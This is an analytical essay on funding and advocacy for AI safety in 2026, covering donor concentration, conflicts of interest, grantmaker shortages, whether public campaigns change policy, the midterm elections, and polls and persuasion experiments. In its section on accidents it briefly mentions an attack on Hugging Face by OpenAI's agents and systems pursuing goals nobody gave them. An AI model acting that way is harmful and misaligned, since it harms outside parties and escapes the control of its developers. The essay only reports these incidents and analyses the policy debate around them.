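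One remedy is to reward grantees for finding other funders. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered $9.7 million of its $34.3 million as matching pledges, which grantees could collect only if they raised money elsewhere. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal funders and presents this variety as protecting FAR.AI's independence.

Coefficient itself wants to bring in more donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million to causes it recommended, mostly in global health. New donors would make the field less vulnerable to one family's finances. But if they all follow Coefficient's advice, an organisation that Coefficient dislikes will still struggle to get funding.

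### Money from the companies being studied

The OpenAI Foundation plans to fund work on the safety of AI models, and most of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI, which sells them. Anthropic and OpenAI both contribute to the Alignment Project. If Anthropic's staff give as generously as people hope, many organisations that examine the company's models will rely on donors whose wealth depends on its share price.

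This would harm some kinds of work more than others. A mathematician trying to define corrigibility is unlikely to reach a different answer because a donor owns Anthropic shares. But an auditor deciding whether Anthropic's next model is too dangerous to release, or a group campaigning for laws that would slow the company down, could come under pressure. Astralis refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. If every funder did the same, the field would lose most of the new money, so it may be more practical to ask only auditors and policy groups to refuse such donations.

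Under a rule Coefficient adopted in October 2026, it and Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) will by default give the Against Malaria Foundation their shares in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. The rule is meant to let Coefficient fund AI policy without owning part of the companies that a new law would affect. Coefficient foresees hundreds of millions of dollars in such investments by the end of 2027, according to the charity's page on the arrangement.

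This removes the most obvious conflict but leaves a much weaker one, since Coefficient also gives the same charity large sums of cash. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced in August that it was providing $212 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If the donated shares did well, the charity might need less from Coefficient, which could then spend the money elsewhere. A bigger gap is that the rule covers only Coefficient's and Good Ventures' own investments, and many of the donors they hope to advise will hold AI shares themselves.

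TNW raises a different worry, that the budget for auditing AI could shrink just when audits matter most. *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week, though they had risen well above it by early December. How much this matters depends on why the price falls. If AI proves less powerful than investors hoped, safety researchers will probably need less money too. But if a serious accident frightens investors, researchers will need more money as their donors become poorer. Donors can reduce this danger by selling some shares early and giving the cash to organisations that keep reserves.

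### Whether money is still what the field lacks

Muehlhauser argues that the scarcest resource is now people who can decide where the money should go. He expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. He writes that if Coefficient hires one fewer person, that money usually goes unspent for another year. Coefficient often hires fewer people than planned, and it extended this hiring round's deadline because too few people had applied.

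A commenter named Scott found this hard to believe. He appears to be the blogger Scott Alexander, who had announced in *Open Thread 428* that he would help evaluate grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He listed five organisations, including METR and Apollo, that he thought could each use another $10 million. The fund hires part-time evaluators who spend a month or two directing millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this approach works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

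Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. It might want to rely less on Coefficient, have grown since its last grant, or be waiting for someone at Coefficient to review it. It might also be able to use the money fairly well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. He added that most of the new staff time would go into planning and finding founders, which takes much longer than judging applications.

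This is a good answer, but it concedes part of Scott's point. An organisation looking for a second funder is short of money, even if Coefficient has plenty. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's own experience also suggests a shortage. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the fund published recommendations for more grants than Tallinn was paying for, hoping other donors would fund the rest. At grantmaking.ai, reviewers endorsed 91 applications, but the money ran out after 33.

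The evidence on whether researchers are scarce is also mixed. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Yet its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, admits only 4 to 7% of applicants, and that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. Plenty of people want to do this work, but the figures don't show how many of the rejected applicants would be good at it. Experienced managers may be harder to find. Muehlhauser is happy to hire some people straight from university, but he says that beyond a certain number, Coefficient would need more senior staff to supervise them.

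Spending faster is also risky. Another commenter said that Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. If a grant can make things worse, a shortage of careful grantmakers is a good reason to leave some money unspent for a while.

A new donor with billions to give would probably benefit from hiring grantmakers before making many grants. A donor with $50,000 has a trivial sum by Coefficient's standards, but it could fund an application that reviewers endorsed and nobody paid for, or help an organisation become a little less dependent on its main funder. The donor would still have to find a good application or organisation, either personally or by relying on somebody else's judgement.

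## The argument for informing the public

A donor who doubts that safety research will be ready in time can fund public campaigns instead. Advocates give four reasons for such campaigns, often without distinguishing them. Public pressure could make governments act. People have a right to know about a risk that others impose on them, and to refuse it. Publicity could attract researchers and donors. And people who already understand the danger might respond better after an accident. Different reasons require different campaigns, since recruiting means reaching a few thousand unusually able people, while changing a law may take millions of voters.

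### A right to refuse the risk

When MIRI launched an advertising campaign in November 2026, its chief executive said of the race to superintelligence that "the public never agreed to the risks that come with it" (quoted in *rcc's Shortform*, rcc, 2026). Amodei, who builds AI, agrees at least that society "must have a say in how this technology is used".

This argument holds even if publicity never changes a law, but it can't depend on everyone's individual consent. Drivers and airlines endanger strangers without asking them, and eight billion people will never agree unanimously. Societies usually tolerate such risks if the public knows about them and can vote out the government that sets the rules. By that standard, the public should get honest information about AI and a real political decision, but no single person should have a veto. People in countries without a frontier lab have a stronger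 complaint, because they share the risk and can't vote for anyone who regulates the companies.

The consent argument also restricts what campaigners may do, because exaggerating the danger to win support undermines the informed choice that the argument is supposed to protect. A person who hears a fair account of the danger and still wants AI developed quickly has made an informed choice, even though a campaigner seeking public pressure on governments would consider that a failure.

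### Researchers and donors

The field's first large grants came soon after Bostrom's bestseller, so publicity may well have helped to attract them. More recent evidence is less encouraging. MIRI (2025) tried to raise $6 million in the year Yudkowsky and Soares published their book for general readers. It raised just over $1.8 million, even though another funder had promised to match the first $1.6 million. A cinema advertisement is also a poor way to reach the few very rich people who fund most of the field.

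Publicity is also an inefficient way to recruit, since the field seems to need founders and experienced managers more than enthusiasts. It might still reach one person who goes on to do very important work, but a donor hoping to find such people could probably do better by funding a targeted fellowship or a conference.

### Does public pressure change policy?

The argument from public pressure has four premises:

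1. Campaigns can change what people think about the danger.
2. Their concern can become *salient*, meaning that they rank it high against other issues.
3. Salient concern changes government policy.
4. The new policy lowers the risk.

In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) says he thinks most of the public already agrees that AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them". The usual reason for believing the third premise, which MIRI gives, is that elected policymakers want to please their constituents.

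Political scientists have tested that idea on other subjects. Paul Burstein's 2003 review, *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, found that opinion often has a substantial effect on policy, and a larger one on salient issues. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion with law on 39 policies across the American states. State law matched the majority's view only about half the time, though more often on salient issues.

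Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page were more pessimistic in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which covered 1,779 proposed policy changes. Once they accounted for what affluent people and organised interest groups wanted, the average citizen's preference had almost no effect of its own on policy. Critics reply that affluent and average citizens usually want the same things, so their influence is hard to separate. Still, AI campaigners should take the result seriously, because much of a rich industry opposes what they want.

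Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) offers a reason to inform the public anyway. Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan and argued that business gets its way most easily when voters aren't paying attention. Lawmakers then rely on lobbyists for expertise and nobody punishes them for it, but lobbying becomes less effective once voters care.

None of this shows that a campaign can produce the same effect. Issues often become salient because something has gone wrong, and the same event may persuade politicians directly. When a study finds that policy changes on salient issues, part of the change may be due to the event itself.

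### The nuclear freeze and *The Day After*

Campaigners often cite the nuclear disarmament movement as a precedent. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson argues that mass movements created the pressure that led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Wilson shows that the protests came before the treaties but doesn't test whether the protests caused them.

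The American freeze campaign of the early 1980s asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 as many as a million people marched in New York, and voters in nine of the ten states that held a referendum that year supported a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one. Later that year the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states. The campaign drew as much public attention as an AI campaigner could hope for, but it did not win a freeze.

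The nuclear freeze movement may have had a less direct effect. Reagan's speeches became more conciliatory from January 1984, and the historian Lawrence Wittner credits the peace movement with much of the change in policy. But Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 wanting deep cuts in nuclear weapons, which is at least as good an explanation of the 1987 treaty. Some of Reagan's defenders argue that the new missiles gave the Soviet Union a reason to negotiate. If they are right, a freeze in 1983 would have prevented the deployment that made the treaty possible. A movement can therefore be right about a danger and influence policy, yet still demand a policy that wouldn't have helped.

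*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, reached about 100 million Americans on 20 November 1983. William Adams and colleagues surveyed people before and after the broadcast and reported in *Before and After The Day After* (1986) that opinions had hardly changed. Many viewers already thought nuclear war would be terrible, so the film taught them little about that.

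Reagan watched *The Day After* privately about a month before it aired in November 1983, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He also received a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war plans that autumn, and a NATO exercise in November alarmed Soviet leaders, so nobody can isolate the film's effect on his policy. But although the film was made for a mass audience, the best-documented reaction to it came from one powerful man at a private screening. That fits the case for quietly persuading policymakers at least as well as the case for mass campaigns.

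### The 2026 midterm elections

American voters could put pressure on politicians over AI in the November 2026 midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, Democrats won control of Congress, and well-funded groups that support faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs candidates who favour regulating AI and data centres, won all six races where it spent money, though a committee can choose races it expects to win.

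Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that AI's effect on the results is unclear. In a poll they cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more said the same of corruption and the cost of living. The question also combined worries about AI with worries about data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that big majorities opposed building data centres in their own communities. People can object to a data centre because of noise or electricity prices without having any opinion about superintelligence.

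The prospect of new rules affected politics even before the election. In early October, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) described industry leaders preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. After the election, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) noted that the new Congress had an appetite for strict AI regulation, but that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

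Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who have made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. If only they supported a strict bill, it would be 25 senators and 170 representatives short of overriding a veto. It would also lack a simple majority in either chamber, so it would fail before reaching the president. The count is rough because an AI model, Claude, did the first grading, and Amram checked the House results less thoroughly than the Senate ones. Members might also vote differently on a particular law than their statements or silence would suggest.

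### Would the new policy lower the risk?

Wiblin defends the fourth premise by arguing that AI development depends on a few things governments can find. He writes that only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and that they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. He thinks the US government would have little difficulty stopping the race at home if it made doing so its top priority.

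China is the harder part. Wiblin suggests that the United States could persuade it with technical briefings, offer concessions, make threats or, as a last resort, sabotage Chinese projects. Sabotage could start a conflict between nuclear powers, so a policy that needed it might not lower the total risk. 80,000 Hours' *Julian Gewirtz on the AI risks that actually scare Beijing* gives a more hopeful argument. Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China policy, thinks American regulation at home would be a "costly signal" that Washington takes the danger seriously. He expects China's own sense of the risks to matter even more.

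Much also depends on what a law requires. For example, 80,000 Hours reports Wiblin's proposal to make companies use a minimum share of their computing power to serve customers. Raising that minimum from 70% to 90% would cut the share left for developing new models from at most 30% to at most 10%. A regulator could therefore slow development without closing down existing products, provided inspectors could tell which computers were serving customers and which were developing models.

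Some bills could make things worse. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) describes draft language for licensing independent evaluators that might exclude METR and Apollo, two of the best-known groups that test frontier models. Proposed conditions include being a for-profit organisation and not hiring recent employees of the labs. Voters could find both conditions sensible, and protesters are unlikely to object to them. Public anger about data centres is also poorly targeted. It might slow AI development by limiting computing power, or it might just move the buildings to another state or country.

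### After an accident

Some writers on AI governance use the term *risk awareness moment* for the point after which concern about extreme risks is high enough to make drastic measures possible, though not inevitable. An accident could cause such a moment, but so could a book or a gradual change of opinion. Who needs to be concerned depends on the measure. An agreement between companies might require only their leaders to be concerned, while a national law requires concern among officials and probably much of the public. A treaty requires enough concern in more than one country.

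Such a moment might also come too late, or never, if AI improved so fast that most people had no time to change their minds. And leaders who realize how powerful AI is may decide they want it first. Campaigners therefore have reason to start early and to explain why winning the race could still end badly.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed what can happen when an accident comes before agreement on how to respond. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's answer to an alarming series of safety failures. The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but President Trump called it only "morally binding". Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was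 just "a start".

Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the midterm backlash, and expects that a meaningful slowdown will probably take another incident at least as shocking. 80,000 Hours argues that what governments do then will depend on "the ideas lying around". ethanelasky also wants an ambitious bill ready, and compares it to the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

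That comparison is less comforting than it sounds, since many people regret the PATRIOT Act. A frightened legislature will pass what is available, whether or not it is wise. The argument is therefore a clearer case for paying people to draft and criticise laws now than for advertising. Public understanding could still do something important by helping people interpret an accident. Amodei warns that people can easily dismiss the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure. Someone who already knew that trained systems can pursue goals nobody gave them would have less reason to dismiss it that way.

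### The case for quiet persuasion

The opposing view is that campaigners should spend their effort on the few policymakers and experts whose decisions matter. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument for plans that a small group can carry out is still one of the best cases for this view.

In June 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote that for several years people who expected AI to transform the world were talking to policymakers who saw something closer to a new consumer app or cryptocurrency. It was hard to win support for strong rules, or to design them well for systems that didn't exist yet. Many safety advocates, including Anthropic, therefore asked for measures that would keep options open, such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and better data on AI's effects on jobs.

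This approach also has a practical advantage. ethanelasky describes the AI bills before Congress as less salient and polarised than most issues, which leaves their wording open to change. A well-informed adviser can get a bad clause removed through an informal conversation, but may find nobody willing to amend a bill once it has become a test of party loyalty.

Wilson replies that quiet conversations between experts have not produced the biggest changes in society, and that companies facing strong commercial pressure won't slow down unless the public forces governments to intervene. The history of the freeze campaign doesn't support so general a claim, but Culpepper's work supports the narrower claim that quiet politics tends to favour whoever has the most lobbyists. In AI, the companies have the most. Amodei concedes that the modest measures "are not enough".

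Private persuasion also can't create *common knowledge*, where people know something, know that others know it, and so on. A hundred legislators might each worry about AI but keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. Briefing them separately could leave them all silent, while a public statement could free them to speak. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi valued the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement partly for this reason, even though it didn't propose a specific policy.

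Public pressure probably has more influence over whether Congress passes a law, and quiet work has more influence over whether the law is any good. If so, neither is much use alone. Supporters of a law currently lack the votes to pass it, so more public concern would probably help. The draft rules on evaluators suggest that expert attention is already urgent.

### What the campaigns do

ControlAI, a group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, combines the two methods. According to its *Superintelligent AI*, the group informs the public through journalists and video makers, helps people write to their representatives, and then briefs the representatives in person. Politicians learn from the letters that their constituents care, and from the briefings what those constituents want.

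ControlAI says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. More than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign. The British supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, but they make up less than a tenth of the two houses of Parliament. Signing a statement is also much easier for a politician than voting for a law that a powerful industry opposes. ControlAI's own figures are good evidence that it can get politicians to listen, but not that it can get a law passed.

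MIRI's campaign aims directly at the public. MIRI made a film with the agency Don't Panic and planned to show it in cinemas, alongside outdoor advertising in New York. The website, *Do not accept*, presents the risks of AI as terms and conditions that companies have signed everyone up for, and invites visitors to refuse them. One term is "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone". The site's first evidence for this is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, whose signatories said only that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Many of them think extinction is possible but unlikely, so a campaign about informed consent should describe their position more carefully.

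rcc criticised the campaign for a different reason. Neither the film nor the website defined superintelligence, and the film asserted that it threatens everyone without explaining why. Viewers would learn that human extinction is bad, which they already believed, and would then be asked to stop something with no obvious connection to it. They might also confuse it with "Super Intelligence", the name that Trump had ordered the federal government to use for AI in general. ControlAI, by contrast, defines the term on its front page, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation".

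Two commenters defended the film. Caleb Biddulph thought many people already distrust AI companies and know from films like *The Terminator* that AI might turn on humanity, so an emotional appeal can come first and the explanation later. Seth Herd argued that seeing no advertising at all suggests to people that hardly anyone cares. rcc agreed that emotion is useful but wanted it attached to an argument. The disagreement depends on what viewers already believe, so MIRI could settle much of it by asking a sample of them what they thought the film was about. The consent argument, however, requires an explanation whatever viewers already believe.

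On its page for volunteers, MIRI asks people to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others make the same pledge. The condition addresses a common problem in organising protests, which is that people who would join a large march don't want to be one of 200 at a small one.

Wiblin's seven tasks are for people who can't change jobs. The first is to talk candidly to friends, family and colleagues, because people judge which opinions are reasonable partly by what those they trust say. The second is to post on social media, where he thinks paid networks of fake accounts are making support for an unregulated AI race seem more common than it is. The third is to write to, call and visit elected representatives. None of these costs much money, and a friend can ask questions in a conversation, which isn't possible with an advertisement. But the friends of people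 who read about AI risk are probably not typical voters, so this kind of persuasion may mostly reach people who are already fairly well informed.

### Where the 2026 calls for slower development came from

Most of the evidence suggests that people inside the companies and the accident, rather than public pressure, led the labs to call for a slowdown. This weakens the case for counting that call as a large success for campaigners.

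In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that companies might soon automate AI research, and that competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) connected the letter with OpenAI's security incident.

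Amodei's September essay cites recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack as reasons to slow down, but not public opinion. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

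People don't always know or admit why they act, so these statements aren't conclusive, but the content of the proposals supports them. Voters in 2026 were angry about data centres, so a company giving in to them would presumably have offered something on data centres. The proposed limits on recursive self-improvement are what one would expect from people worried by what they saw at work.

Critics suggest more self-interested motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed new rules for everyone. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest the real reason could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending their investors' money. A slowdown could help a leading company keep its position or cut its costs. These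 motives explain the chief executives' behaviour better than that of over a thousand employees, many of whom own shares that could lose value if progress slowed.

Outside opinion probably had some indirect influence. Amodei writes that companies copy a rival's responsible practices when job candidates cite them as a reason for joining the rival, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. 80,000 Hours also argues that competition for staff makes companies want to look like the good guys. The prospect of a less friendly Congress also gave companies a reason to propose rules they could accept before others wrote stricter ones.

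Insiders also influenced the public. Amram thinks legislation would be more likely after another "Coxon-level media event". Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew wide attention to the risk of extinction. Campaigners didn't create that event, but years of campaigning may have made journalists and voters more willing to take it seriously.

The insiders have not yet persuaded Washington. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the November proposals got a cool reception outside Anthropic. The employees and Amodei are asking for measures that need government support, so a movement could help decide whether a slowdown happens even if it did little to start the calls for one.

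## What polls and experiments show about public opinion

A campaign that works through public pressure needs more from voters than agreement. Someone can believe AI is likely to end humanity without feeling anxious about it, or feel anxious and still care more about the price of food. Even a voter who puts AI first may never write a letter or change their vote. Pollsters mostly measure belief and worry, but politicians have more reason to respond to how high voters rank an issue and whether they act on it.

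The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought this likely and left AI out of their top two.

That leaves about 2% who both expected extinction and ranked AI highly, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, roughly one in 18 ranked AI highly. These fractions come from rounded percentages, so the real difference could be larger or nonexistent. But people who expected extinction seem to have been hardly any more likely to treat AI as a top issue.

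A voter worried about rent and a sick parent might have put AI third, so this result doesn't show that voters don't care about it. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see it in their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court did it.

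### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Three months after that poll, the danger got wide publicity when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven paragraphs on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the post had 104 million views by the next day, although one person can account for several views.

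Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at Coxon's former employer, Anthropic, responded to the warning by saying that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He conceded that the company, despite its efforts, still lacked a plan for aligning a superintelligence. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that Coxon then told the BBC that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened", and that the heads of several labs endorsed a slowdown. It also reports that President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and soon called the fears a hoax.

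The story also reached people who don't follow AI policy. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother who was walking home from her children's school when she read the warnings on her phone and stopped suddenly in the street.

### What the polls found afterwards

Public First polled 2,064 American adults for POLITICO from 13 to 15 September, asking how great a risk they saw that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity. About 17% called it almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. News outlets added these together and reported that 63% of Americans feared the end of humanity. Landymore (2026) covered the poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but respondents had rated the size of the risk, not how frightened they were. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% could reasonably call that a moderate risk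 without being frightened.

The share of people who seem to believe in the danger depends heavily on the question.

| Date and sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, 1,770 adults | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| September 2026, 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
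| September 2026, same poll | The risk is significant, or destruction is almost certain | 37% |
| October 2026, registered voters | Worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | 62% |

SmarterArticles's claim that belief "rose on cue" is unsupported, because it compares the first figure, from a YouGov poll for Yahoo News, with the 63% in September, and the two polls asked different questions. The same method would imply that belief halved between October 2025 and the following June. In the YouGov poll, 63% already thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) also reported that around 60% of people in various polls since 2023 had been concerned about losing control of AI. The September and October figures look much like the earlier ones.

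A better test is to ask the same question before and after. Reuters/Ipsos did this with a more general question, whether AI was having a negative effect on society. Lange (2026) reported in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* that the share saying yes rose from 36% in August to 39% in a poll that ended on 20 September, the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 percentage points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the change is about √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, so the rise may be real or may be due to chance.

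In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown. Some 55% thought slowing down would be good, 13% thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing development and continuing it, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue.

Support for restraint was still high later in the month, when AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. The poll found that 64% thought AI was moving too fast (Associated Press, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten also wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

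Voters were still worried about AI in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5. Of the registered voters surveyed, 62% worried that AI could endanger humanity's future, and 57%, including a third of Republicans, thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough. These figures come from a Chinese-language account of the poll, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) adds that most voters wanted new regulations.

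Other measures suggest that the public had been growing more worried about AI for years before Coxon resigned. SmarterArticles cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by mid-2026. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. An earlier Annenberg Public Policy Center survey found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI. If campaigners find the public more receptive than it was in 2023, this gradual change may be a bigger reason than the events of one week in September.

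### Did AI become a bigger issue for voters?

The salience of AI was low before the resignation. The evidence includes the 6% in The Argument's poll and an April survey of senior congressional staff in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Asked which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms, 93% of the staff named inflation and the cost of living, and 6% named AI or data centres. Staff can be wrong about voters, but their impression matters because they advise legislators.

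Polls before the November midterms found that voters cared most about familiar issues such as the economy and health care. In Pew's early October results, the economy was the top issue (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). In late October, voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Half of registered voters called the economy "extremely important", and half said the same of health care (Khatib, 2026, *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*). The economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey (cited in EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

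None of these polls shows whether AI's rank rose in September, because none repeated a ranking question asked before the resignation. AI might have gone from 6% to 12% and back, or risen and stayed up. But any rise did not bring AI anywhere near the top by election day. This is compatible with the earlier poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, since a voter can call many issues major.

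Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, is very worried about AI but doesn't think it should be most Americans' top concern. Campaigners may not need it to rank first. Lawmakers follow majority opinion more closely on salient issues, but an issue that ranks fifth could still be salient enough to matter.

In a *New York Times*/Siena poll published a week after the resignation, 42% of voters said they trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% said Democrats. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, observed that Democrats led on every other issue in the poll and that neither party had a settled position on AI. So even a voter who cared a great deal about AI would have had trouble expressing that concern by choosing a party.

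There is less evidence about what people did. SmarterArticles argues that belief rose in September while behaviour stayed the same, and its main evidence is a march in London that drew about 300 people. PauseAI, one of the organisers, called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The march took place on 28 February, more than six months before Coxon resigned, so it can't show how anyone reacted to the events of September. It was also held in London, while the polls are American. It is good evidence that very few people were willing to march early in the year, when surveys already found widespread concern.

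SmarterArticles also points out that AI was not among the sixteen categories in Gallup's March survey of national worries. Respondents could not choose a category that Gallup did not offer, so the omission mostly shows what Gallup thought worth asking about. Open questions, where people answer in their own words, would better measure how often AI comes to mind.

### Experiments on changing people's minds

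Polls taken after a news story can't show what caused a change in opinion. Researchers can get better evidence of the cause by giving people something to read, watch or hear and asking them about the topic before and afterwards.

In 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, had 500 American and Dutch adults read news articles or watch videos about the danger from AI. The participants were recruited online in ten groups of 50. On average, their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles. Participants also listed the events they thought most likely to cause extinction, and about 40% moved AI up the list or added it afterward.

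That second measure counted people who moved AI up but did not subtract those who moved it down, so some of the 40% may just have given a different answer the second time. The study also had no comparison group that saw something unrelated. And when people are asked what might destroy humanity right after watching a video about AI doing so, some will give the answer they think the researcher wants. The study is mostly of historical interest now, because many participants in 2023 were probably hearing the idea for the first time.

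A more recent test took place at a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results.

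Audience members chose among seven ranges to estimate how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares summarise as a rise from 50% to 70%. That summary makes the change look bigger than it was. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Of the rest, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

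The effect depended on how much people already knew.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row represents two people changing their minds, so it is very weak evidence about experts. But the general pattern is plausible, and it suggests that talks may have less effect as more people hear the arguments elsewhere. After September, fewer people would have come to the lecture knowing only a little.

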